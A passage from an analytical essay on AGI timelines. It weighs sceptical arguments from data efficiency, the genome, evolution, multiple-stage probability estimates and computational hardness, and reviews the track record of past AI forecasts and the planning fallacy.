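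Kokotajlo's worked example is data efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from a little data. The bad version of the argument is that AGI is far away because people learn from far less data than AI does, and a person who learned as inefficiently as AI would be severely disabled. He replies that a bird as wasteful of energy as an aeroplane would soon die, but aeroplanes work fine.

The good version first argues that AI would need the property. Data is plentiful for driving trucks or answering customers' calls, but AI that did only such jobs wouldn't transform the world. Transformative AI would have to run companies, command armies and design new kinds of chips, and experience in those jobs is scarce. If it learned them much more slowly than people do, its skills would be out of date by the time it had them, or it would make a lot of expensive mistakes while learning.

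The sceptic then argues that researchers won't solve the problem soon, since they have already tried for decades. Larger networks learn from less data, but the sceptic says that on the current trend, even networks several orders of magnitude bigger would need more data than people do. A computer could search for a better learning method, but evolution's search took so long that a few orders of magnitude more computing power probably wouldn't be enough. The sceptic also sees no obvious reason why only a brain-sized network could learn efficiently, so if decades of work on small networks haven't produced efficient learning, another decade of work on big ones probably won't either.

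Kokotajlo called this a good argument but wasn't persuaded by it. He had made up its factual claims to show what a good argument would look like, and some of them seemed false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly for two claims that turned out to be false: that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency, and that control would take decades to solve.

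Nearly six years later, the claim that AI needs human-like data efficiency looks weaker than the claim that researchers won't achieve it soon. Training still takes vastly more words than a child hears, but trained agents can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in a few attempts. Whether AI needs this efficiency also depends on whether the goal is to transform the world or to reach AGI. Kokotajlo's sceptic has to show that AI couldn't transform the world without learning as efficiently as people do. A sceptic about AGI has less to prove, because an AI that needed thousands of examples to learn a new job would fail at much of the work people do, even if it transformed the world.

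Energy efficiency is an easier case, because AGI can do without most of the brain's remarkable efficiency. In a comment on his essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on his local minimum wage. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so that would allow about 200 kilowatts for each artificial worker.

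### Building a brain-like learner without understanding the brain

The essay bears on Allen and Greaves's claim that even people who build a mind from scratch can't escape the complexity brake. Byrnes agrees with them about neuroscience. He thinks the brain probably does some useful things in ways that people will never be able to explain for practical purposes.

One of Byrnes's examples is a circuit that the engineer Adrian Thompson described in 1996. Thompson produced it through artificial evolution on a computer chip rather than designing it himself. It had 37 logic gates and did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, some of its transistors didn't act as on-off switches, and it relied partly on stray electrical effects. Byrnes expects neurons to be at least as messy, since natural selection can make use of any physical side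 effect that happens to help.

Another example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that helps control the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists have a complete map of its connections and have studied it for decades, and they still can't fully explain how it works. But the cluster's function is to produce a rhythm, and Byrnes points out that a programmer can do that with a single line of code.

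Engineers therefore need to know what useful thing a brain circuit does, not how it works, and Byrnes argues that what it does can't be too complicated. A circuit is useful because it exploits some regularity in the world, so people should be able to describe that regularity and write a program that exploits it too. He reaches the odd conclusion that the main principles of human intelligence will be much easier to understand than those of the whole nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons. Researchers know what human intelligence does, which includes holding conversations and inventing things, but any detail of the worm's nervous system might be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once every five generations, and there is no good way to find out which.

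Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine for learning and prediction. He is much less confident about the older parts that produce instincts. An instinct might exist only because it helps in 500 situations and does harm in 499 others. He believes researchers already vaguely understand the neocortex, but he calls this a gut feeling without much justification. He also acknowledges that many neuroscientists who know far more than he does expect the brain to take centuries to understand.

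Byrnes's claim that anything useful must have a fairly simple description is true of a rhythm, but it is doubtful for much of what people know. Nobody has written a short program that contains good English or good scientific judgement, though developers have written a fairly short program that learned English from examples. So his argument is stronger for the learning method than for the resulting knowledge.

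### How much design the genome can hold

Kurzweil used the size of the genome to try to calculate how simple the brain's design must be. He made this argument in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and again in his reply to Allen. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, but a lot of it is repetition, with one sequence occurring hundreds of thousands of times. Kurzweil estimated that only 23 million bytes remain without the repetition, which was less than Microsoft Word took up. By 2010 he was using a figure of about 50 million.

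By Kurzweil's estimate, a description of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take up about a million times as much space as the genome. The genome therefore can't list them, and instead specifies processes that start with a lot of randomness and then organize themselves. Kurzweil also stressed how repetitive the brain's structure is. The cerebellum, which helps people learn skills like catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times. He believed the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

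The biologist PZ Myers thought this was a basic mistake. Myers (2010) argued in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the information in a seed doesn't limit the complexity of what grows from it, because growth involves countless interactions and each can add information. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must be simple. Myers accepted that the cortex is full of similar parts, but he argued that each of its neurons is also "as unique as a snowflake", and that these differences matter and aren't in the genome.

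*The Genomic Code* (2024) explains why it is misleading to call a genome a blueprint. The parts of a genome don't correspond directly to parts of the body in the way that the parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building. The paper says the genome is more like a generative model, a compressed description from which development can produce an organism. This counts against the idea of reading the brain's wiring from DNA, but Kurzweil denied having suggested that. His own account, which includes self-organizing processes, is fairly close to the paper's.

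Myers is right that a small genome doesn't limit the complexity of an adult brain, but someone building AGI doesn't have to design an adult brain. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the billions of weights it produces, because most of the information in the weights comes from the training text. Myers's processor also gets its software from outside, much as a child learns from the world and from other people. The genome's small size is therefore decent evidence that a short description of a general learner exists. That is enough for Kurzweil to answer the claim that the software would need trillions of lines.

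The size of the genome is less helpful for forecasting. A genome only works inside a living cell, where chemistry does much that a programmer would have to do deliberately. A short design can also take a very long time to find. The number of possible sequences of fifty million bytes has more than 120 million digits, and almost none of those sequences would produce a mind.

In his first attack on Kurzweil, which Gizmodo republished, Myers wrote that biologists hadn't even worked out how a protein's sequence determines its folded shape, which he considered an essential first step. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in an international test with high accuracy. It learned from known examples, without a complete theory of folding. Myers was talking about simulating the growth of a brain, which remains far out of reach, but the case shows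 that engineers can get a useful answer without the understanding that seemed to be required first.

### What evolution's long search shows

Evolution took billions of years to find a design for general intelligence. A forum post, *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, uses this as evidence that AGI is hard. (A steelman is the strongest version of a view that the writer doesn't hold.) It argues that evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and that it needed a population the size of a planet and an enormous amount of experience, so AGI is more likely to be extremely expensive too. The post largely accepts Kokotajlo's point about complexity. It says that evolved things look complicated mostly because they are badly designed, so intelligence probably requires only a small part of the brain's complexity, though that part may still be large.

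Repeating evolution's search by brute force won't produce AGI within five years, because it would take too much computation. According to LessWrong, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that matching all the computation involved would take more than a century of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips. If chips double in power every two years, a century multiplies computing power by about a quadrillion. Estimates by Genewein and colleagues imply that falling prices and rising investment now multiply the computing power used in training by almost four each year. Even at that rate, a quadrillion-fold increase would take 26 years, and investment can't keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year for nearly that long.

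But AI developers can train a system directly for the abilities they want, whereas natural selection favoured intelligence only when it helped an animal to leave more descendants. They can also adjust billions of weights after every batch of examples, while natural selection works one generation at a time. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit on the computation needed for AGI than to a prediction of it.

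Optimists have argued that since evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do it fairly soon. Shulman and Bostrom examined a serious problem with this argument in 2012. Even if intelligence were so unlikely that it evolved on only one planet in a trillion trillion, anyone who wondered how hard it was to produce would live on a planet where it had evolved. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that we can only see evidence that is compatible with someone being there to observe it.

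How much this weakens the argument depends on an unresolved dispute in philosophy. Some philosophers think that a person's existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers. If intelligence evolves easily, many more planets have observers, so on this view human existence is evidence that it does evolve easily. Others think that, in a universe large enough to contain observers either way, the fact that humans evolved is almost no evidence about how hard it was.

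The selection effect distorts evidence from other species much less. Human observers had to have human ancestors, but they would have existed even if every bird were stupid. Birds evolved complex brains independently of mammals (*Birds Separately Evolved Complex Brains*, 2025). When two lineages evolve something similar, it is less likely that either was extremely lucky. But birds and mammals shared an ancestor with a brain, so the comparison is no evidence of how hard that ancestor's brain was to evolve. Also, no bird has developed language or science.

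Under the hard-steps model, we also can't tell from the dates of evolution's steps how hard they were, because of the selection effect. The model, which goes back to work by the physicist Brandon Carter in 1983, assumes that intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a step as hard if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. If planets stay habitable for six billion years and intelligence requires five hard steps in a fixed order, life will complete all five on very few of them. On those few, the steps come about a billion years apart on average. That is true whether a typical step would normally take a hundred billion years or a hundred trillion, because planets where a step took that long have no observers.

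The model may be wrong. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Daniel Mills and colleagues challenge its basic assumptions by looking at how life and the Earth's surface changed together. They suggest there may have been no hard steps, and that life mostly had to wait for changes in the environment, such as a rise in oxygen to sufficient levels. In that case, the long delay before humans appeared would be due more to geology than to the difficulty of evolving intelligence. They think something like humans was more likely to evolve than the hard-steps model implies, though they don't say our species was inevitable.

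For AGI, it also matters which evolutionary steps were hard. The usual candidates include the origin of life and the first complex cells, and AI developers don't have to repeat either. Only a hard step between the first brains and human thought would be a reason to expect AGI to be hard to build. Intelligence evolved independently in birds, which makes a hard step between the first brains and crow-level intelligence less likely.

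## Two formal arguments: many requirements and computational hardness

The hard-steps model multiplies the chances of several unlikely events to explain why intelligent life might be rare. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer, who ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, applied similar arithmetic to AI. They wrote the essay for a contest by the foundation Open Philanthropy, which set a demanding definition of AGI. People had to be able to train the AI quickly and affordably to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI already in wide use that did most human work for under $25 an hour, and they called it transformative AGI.

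"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Condition | Chance, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Somebody finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
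| Companies invent good, cheap robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

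The result is a chance of 0.4%, or one in 250.

The cost condition, at 16%, lowers it most. This figure depends on an estimate that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, at least 100,000 times as many as Erdil assumes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the hardware of 2023 was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain and expected it to improve by no more than about two within 15 years. AGI would then have to run on roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation. They thought this was unlikely, but didn't rule it out because they were very unsure how much computation AGI needs. With Erdil's figure for the brain, most or all of the gap disappears.

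### The multiple-stage fallacy

A standard objection to estimates like this is the "multiple-stage fallacy", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2016, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as his example. *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) recounts that Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at 2%. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%, or about 86% for each of the two remaining stages.

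Multiplying is a valid way to find the chance that ten things all happen, as long as each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. The objection is that people tend to guess these probabilities too low. They are reluctant to call any step 97% likely, even when it is, and they leave out alternative routes. If a step can succeed in either of two independent ways, each with a 60% chance, its overall chance is 84%. These errors compound quickly, since ten steps at 60% give 0.6%, while ten steps at 90% give 35%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step in AI development is 60% or 90% likely.

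Yudkowsky's main complaint, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people forget to update their estimates as they move from one stage to the next. A forecaster who considers a late stage has to assume that all the earlier ones went well, and if they did, the whole problem was probably easier than it looked.

Suppose AGI requires ten steps. There is a 50% chance that AGI is easy, in which case each step has a 90% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying these chances as if the steps were independent gives 0.6%. The correct probability that all ten succeed is 17%, almost all of it from the easy case. Anyone who saw the first nine steps succeed would be nearly certain that AGI was easy, and would give the tenth about a 90% chance.

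People may also make the opposite mistake. Psychologists have reported that people often don't multiply the probabilities of each stage, and so overrate plans in which many things must go right. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain this. If success at one stage usually makes success at the next more likely, people who don't multiply their everyday guesses aren't entirely foolish.

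Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They wrote that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they checked their own for missing routes and missing updates. They kept the steps general enough that none assumed a particular kind of algorithm. They also adjusted their numbers for a world on its way to transformative AGI. In that world, they expected companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but they also expected more regulation and a higher risk of war.

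This is a much better defence than Silver had, but some of the numbers still look low. An AGI that costs under $25 an hour to run probably doesn't need an enormous amount of hardware, so the chance of making enough chips for it should be higher than 46%. Working AGI would also help engineers design robots. The ten chances average about 58% (the geometric mean), and they would have to average 79% for the total to reach 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought reaching 10% would require unreasonably high numbers. An average of 79% is high, but a forecaster who thinks the steps are strongly linked could arrive at it.

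### Which conditions AGI needs

Most of this estimate isn't about AGI, which is the bigger problem with using it against short timelines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that an expensive superhuman AGI wouldn't meet their definition. AI that can do nearly all cognitive work needs the right algorithms and must learn new jobs reasonably well, though not necessarily faster than people do. It doesn't need robots, a price below $25 an hour or a vast number of new chips, though these matter for its spread through the economy.

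The five possible derailments fall in between. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of AI chips and delay AGI itself. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set their estimates for war and regulation higher partly because they expected governments to react once somebody had built AGI. If we leave the derailments aside, "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" implies a 60% chance that somebody has the algorithms for AGI by 2043, and a 24% chance that somebody has them and the AGI also learns faster than people.

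Three and a half years later, 60% for the algorithms looks too low, now that AI has learned to play unfamiliar games and helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The condition about fast learning is harder to judge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that machines can't easily speed up the years of repeated attempts and feedback through which people learn many skills. Continual learning is still unsolved, but agents learn games quickly and trained systems are easy to copy, which both make the condition more likely to be met.

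If hardware keeps getting cheaper at the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, its cost will fall about 440-fold in 15 years, compared with the hundredfold that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated as a limit. Investment has also grown fast enough so far to help meet the condition on chips and power. Moravec's paradox gives more reason to expect delay on robots than on any other condition. No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI development so far, but one still could in the remaining 16 years.

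The same arithmetic applies to the five abilities, from generalization to reliability, that sceptics often say AI lacks. A forecaster who gives each a 60% chance of arriving within five years, and treats them as independent, gets an 8% chance of all five. If AGI is either easy or hard, as in the example above, the chance is 30%. The second figure seems closer to the truth, because larger models and longer training have improved several of these abilities at once. Having many requirements is a good reason to discount a forecast based on only one of them, but a poor reason to discount a forecast based on how quickly AI has been improving overall.

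### A proof that AI can't learn to be human

Other sceptics look for a mathematical proof instead of relying on a list of guesses. The investor Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that computational complexity is a sounder basis for judging what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence. The most ambitious attempt to apply it is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), in which Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues say they have proved that creating AI with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. A problem is tractable if some algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.

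Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia has perfect data, as many samples as she has time to collect, and any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She has to find a program that fits in her computer's memory and picks human behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. She needs only a non-negligible chance of success. The theorem is that no tractable method can do this, even if human thinking is tractable.

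The proof uses a puzzle that has nothing to do with people. The solver receives strings of ones and zeros, each labeled 0 or 1, and knows that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that problems of this kind are NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

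Suppose Ingenia had a tractable learning method. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, run her method on them several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If one of them clearly beat a coin toss, a good short program would exist. If none did, there would almost certainly be no such program. This would solve the puzzle quickly, so if nobody can do that, Ingenia can't have a tractable method.

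The proof assumes that fast algorithms can't solve every problem in NP, even if they can make random choices (written NP ⊄ BPP). Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The assumption covers random choices because Hirahara's result uses a procedure that makes them. It is slightly stronger than the more famous P ≠ NP, which is the same claim about fast algorithms without randomness.

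Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI developers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual tests but fails in exponentially many situations. They also argue that modelling one ability at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because if it were tractable to model each ability and combine the results, it would be tractable to model the whole.

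### What the proof leaves out

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the proof is about the wrong data. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the puzzle's data, which could come from almost any process that a computer can run quickly. So van Rooij and colleagues have shown only that no tractable method can learn everything of that kind. Computer scientists already knew something similar, and it doesn't follow that machines can't learn human behaviour.

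Guerzhoy shows how little the proof depends on people by replacing "AGI" with recognizing the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that machines can't learn to recognize these photographs, although they learned to in 2012. It would even show that machines can't learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

Real data has structure that makes learning easier. Photographs contain edges and objects, and moves in human chess games follow the rules of chess. A learning method can also have a built-in preference for certain kinds of pattern (an "inductive bias") that suits the data. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had such a bias. These points also undermine the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on how hard the real task is. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's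 by giving her perfect data, but they also made it harder by requiring her method to work on data that no human would produce.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, so a defender of the theorem might look for some part of it that isn't. For example, people can carry out calculations by hand, including codes that are practically impossible to break from their output alone. But they usually write down the intermediate steps, which a machine can learn from, or follow a method that somebody has already published as a program. A machine couldn't learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but neither could another person, and nobody would call that person unintelligent because of it.

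Another reason for doubt, from Hirahara's paper, is that a rule that fits the puzzle's data is easy to find with the method students use to solve simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a *short* program could do the same job, so the puzzle wouldn't stop an engineer with enough memory for a longer one. The defender can correctly reply that cryptography provides examples that seem impossible to learn with a program of any reasonable length, but those examples again raise Guerzhoy's question of whether they have anything to do with what people do.

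The theorem is also about behaving like a person, but AGI only has to do a person's work. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human would have thought of would count as a mistake by Ingenia's standard, even though it would be useful to mathematicians.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures were intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened here or the usual assumptions about hardness are false. Guerzhoy thinks it is clearly more reasonable to doubt the assumptions. This is less clear than he suggests, because the selection effect Shulman and Bostrom described also applies here. His earlier objection is stronger and doesn't depend on this one.

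A proof that would apply just as well to sorting light pictures from dark ones is not evidence about whether AGI is near. Its likelihood ratio is about 1, so it doesn't justify discounting short timelines.

### Hard problems and useful answers

Even if an AGI must solve some problems that are hard in the mathematical sense, that may not matter much. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that hardness results usually assume the worst case and require an exact answer from a method that works on every input. Someone with a practical problem can often drop one of these conditions.

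One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, but computers have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities, because the cases people care about are rarely the worst ones. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Closing that gap could take an enormous amount of computation and would save a delivery company almost nothing.

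People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow barcodes on the floor. Faster hardware and better code also help, because even when the work grows at the same rate for two systems, one can solve much larger problems than the other.

Branwen also quotes Aaronson, who points out that P ≠ NP would probably limit human brains as much as computers. People handle hard problems with imperfect rules of thumb that work well enough, and a machine would only need better ones. This is the most important point for AGI, because a limit that already applies to human intelligence can't stop a machine from matching it. The point doesn't show that machines will find the right rules of thumb soon, and Branwen's essay gives no date for AGI. Hardness still limits some tasks that AGI doesn't have to do, such as breaking well-made codes.

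### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI refuted one of the best-known assumptions about computational hardness, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is met, where each condition involves at most three variables. There are 2^n possible choices, so trying them all quickly becomes infeasible as *n* grows. Cleverer algorithms reduce the work, but the hypothesis held that it must still grow exponentially in the worst case (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). An algorithm that took 1.3^n steps would have been compatible with the hypothesis.

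OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared a day later, with an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered. The "o(n)" in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. The algorithm also counts all the choices that work, which is a harder problem. Both companies wrote their results in Lean.

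That is still far from fast. Suppose, for illustration, that an algorithm took 2 to the power of the square root of *n* steps. With 10,000 variables, it would need 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000, but 2^100 is still more than any computer could manage. The number of steps would also eventually outgrow any fixed power of *n*, so the problem would remain intractable by the usual definition. The refutation is therefore compatible with both P ≠ NP and NP ⊄ BPP.

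The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues unaffected, because the theorem needs only NP ⊄ BPP. Guerzhoy's objection to the theorem is unaffected too. But the failure removes a standard reason for thinking that the work in Ingenia's task must grow exponentially. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data. NP ⊄ BPP implies only that the work outgrows every fixed power of the input's size, which might happen quite slowly. The hypothesis's failure doesn't give anyone a faster way to learn from human behaviour, but a sceptic who wants to claim exponential growth now needs a different reason.

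The practical effect on AI is close to zero. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates that even the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). No computer could store an input that large. Branwen had listed the possibility that a hardness conjecture is false as the least important practical way around hardness, and so far that looks right.

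The refutation is a reason to be slightly less confident in other unproved hardness assumptions, including the one behind van Rooij and colleagues' theorem. But it probably matters more for timelines that a Claude model discovered Anthropic's algorithm. This is evidence that AI can do original research in theoretical computer science, the field sceptics had turned to for proof of AI's limits.

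## Seventy years of predictions that came too early

Sceptics about short timelines can point out that experts have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, that many of their dates have passed, and that the usual explanation afterwards was that AI had proved harder than it looked. If experts keep underestimating the difficulty, today's experts are probably doing so too, and we should move their predicted dates later.

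### What the pioneers said

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. They hoped for "a significant advance" on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language. They didn't promise to solve the whole problem in a summer, though people sometimes say they expected to. But they badly misjudged the main obstacle, which they thought was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have" rather than a lack of computing power.

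*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) went much further. Herbert Simon gave it as a speech in November 1957, predicting that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, forty years after the speech (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

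Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as those that involve rough ground or dealing with customers in person. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is even greater in other jobs. Simon seems to have meant his prediction about machines' abilities literally, and it was wrong.

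The most extreme early prediction is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Another researcher who had spent time with the journalist said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and the article gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Minsky did make an optimistic prediction in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

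The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts are better evidence of hidden difficulty, because he kept updating them. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved sixteen years later in eight years, as we would expect if researchers were discovering new problems faster than they solved known ones.

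### The Lighthill report and a forgotten survey

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field and published his report early in 1973. Lighthill (1973) wrote in the *Lighthill Report* that researchers had started out with "high hopes that are very far from having been realised in 1972". Respected scientists had told him in letters that AI might reach an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and surpass people by 2000. He replied with the inductive argument that people should check how earlier predictions had turned out before believing such new ones. He attributed the failures to the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge, which explodes as a machine learns more. He thought programs that could handle a few toy blocks on a table would therefore fail in a larger world.

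Lighthill was right to doubt those dates, but he was less reliable on particular abilities. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

Most computer scientists at the time were much more cautious than Simon. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American specialists, in which 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% chose 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer, 50 years, was later than in almost all the surveys since. The poll seems to have offered only five options, so some people who chose 50 years may have had 35 in mind. Still, the median answer was a respectable forecast if AGI arrives in 2031, since it predicted 2022 and would have been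 only nine years too early after 59 years.

### A study of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to study the whole record. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median of a group. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used it unchanged.

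Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions often differed by fifty years, and that experts agreed with each other no more than laypeople did. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. But they rejected the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

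The comparison of experts with laypeople turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data contained no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Good all appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the forecasters.

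| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although each is small. People who worked on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts guesses in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that this kind of selection makes median predictions about two decades earlier. It finds only weak evidence that forecasters favour dates about 20 years away, and little evidence that bias is the reason.

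The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. By 2012, a forecast from 1990 could have failed only if it predicted AI within 22 years. Failed forecasts therefore mostly predicted short waits, so comparing them with all forecasts doesn't show whether old and new forecasters think alike. When compared directly, forecasts from before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times. But the six from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

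None of this is strong evidence about the forecasts now in dispute. A habit of putting AI twenty years away might explain a forecast of 2046, but it can't explain why the AI Futures Project and some laboratory leaders expect AGI within a few years. They also risk being proved wrong soon, which forecasters who choose distant dates avoid.

### The planning fallacy

A more general reason to distrust short forecasts is the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe that a project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it on 37 psychology students close to finishing a thesis. They asked each student to predict when they would finish, and when they would finish if everything went as well or as badly as it possibly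 could.

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 |
| Best estimate | 33.9 |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only 30% of the students finished by the date they had called most likely, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. The true overrun was larger than the averages show, because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. When students in other experiments explained why they had missed earlier deadlines, they tended to blame unusual events they didn't expect to happen again.

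The usual remedy is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, finds out how they went, and uses the results to predict the new one. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that this avoids having to guess which events will cause trouble. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) presented the first practical use of the method, forecasting the cost of large transport projects.

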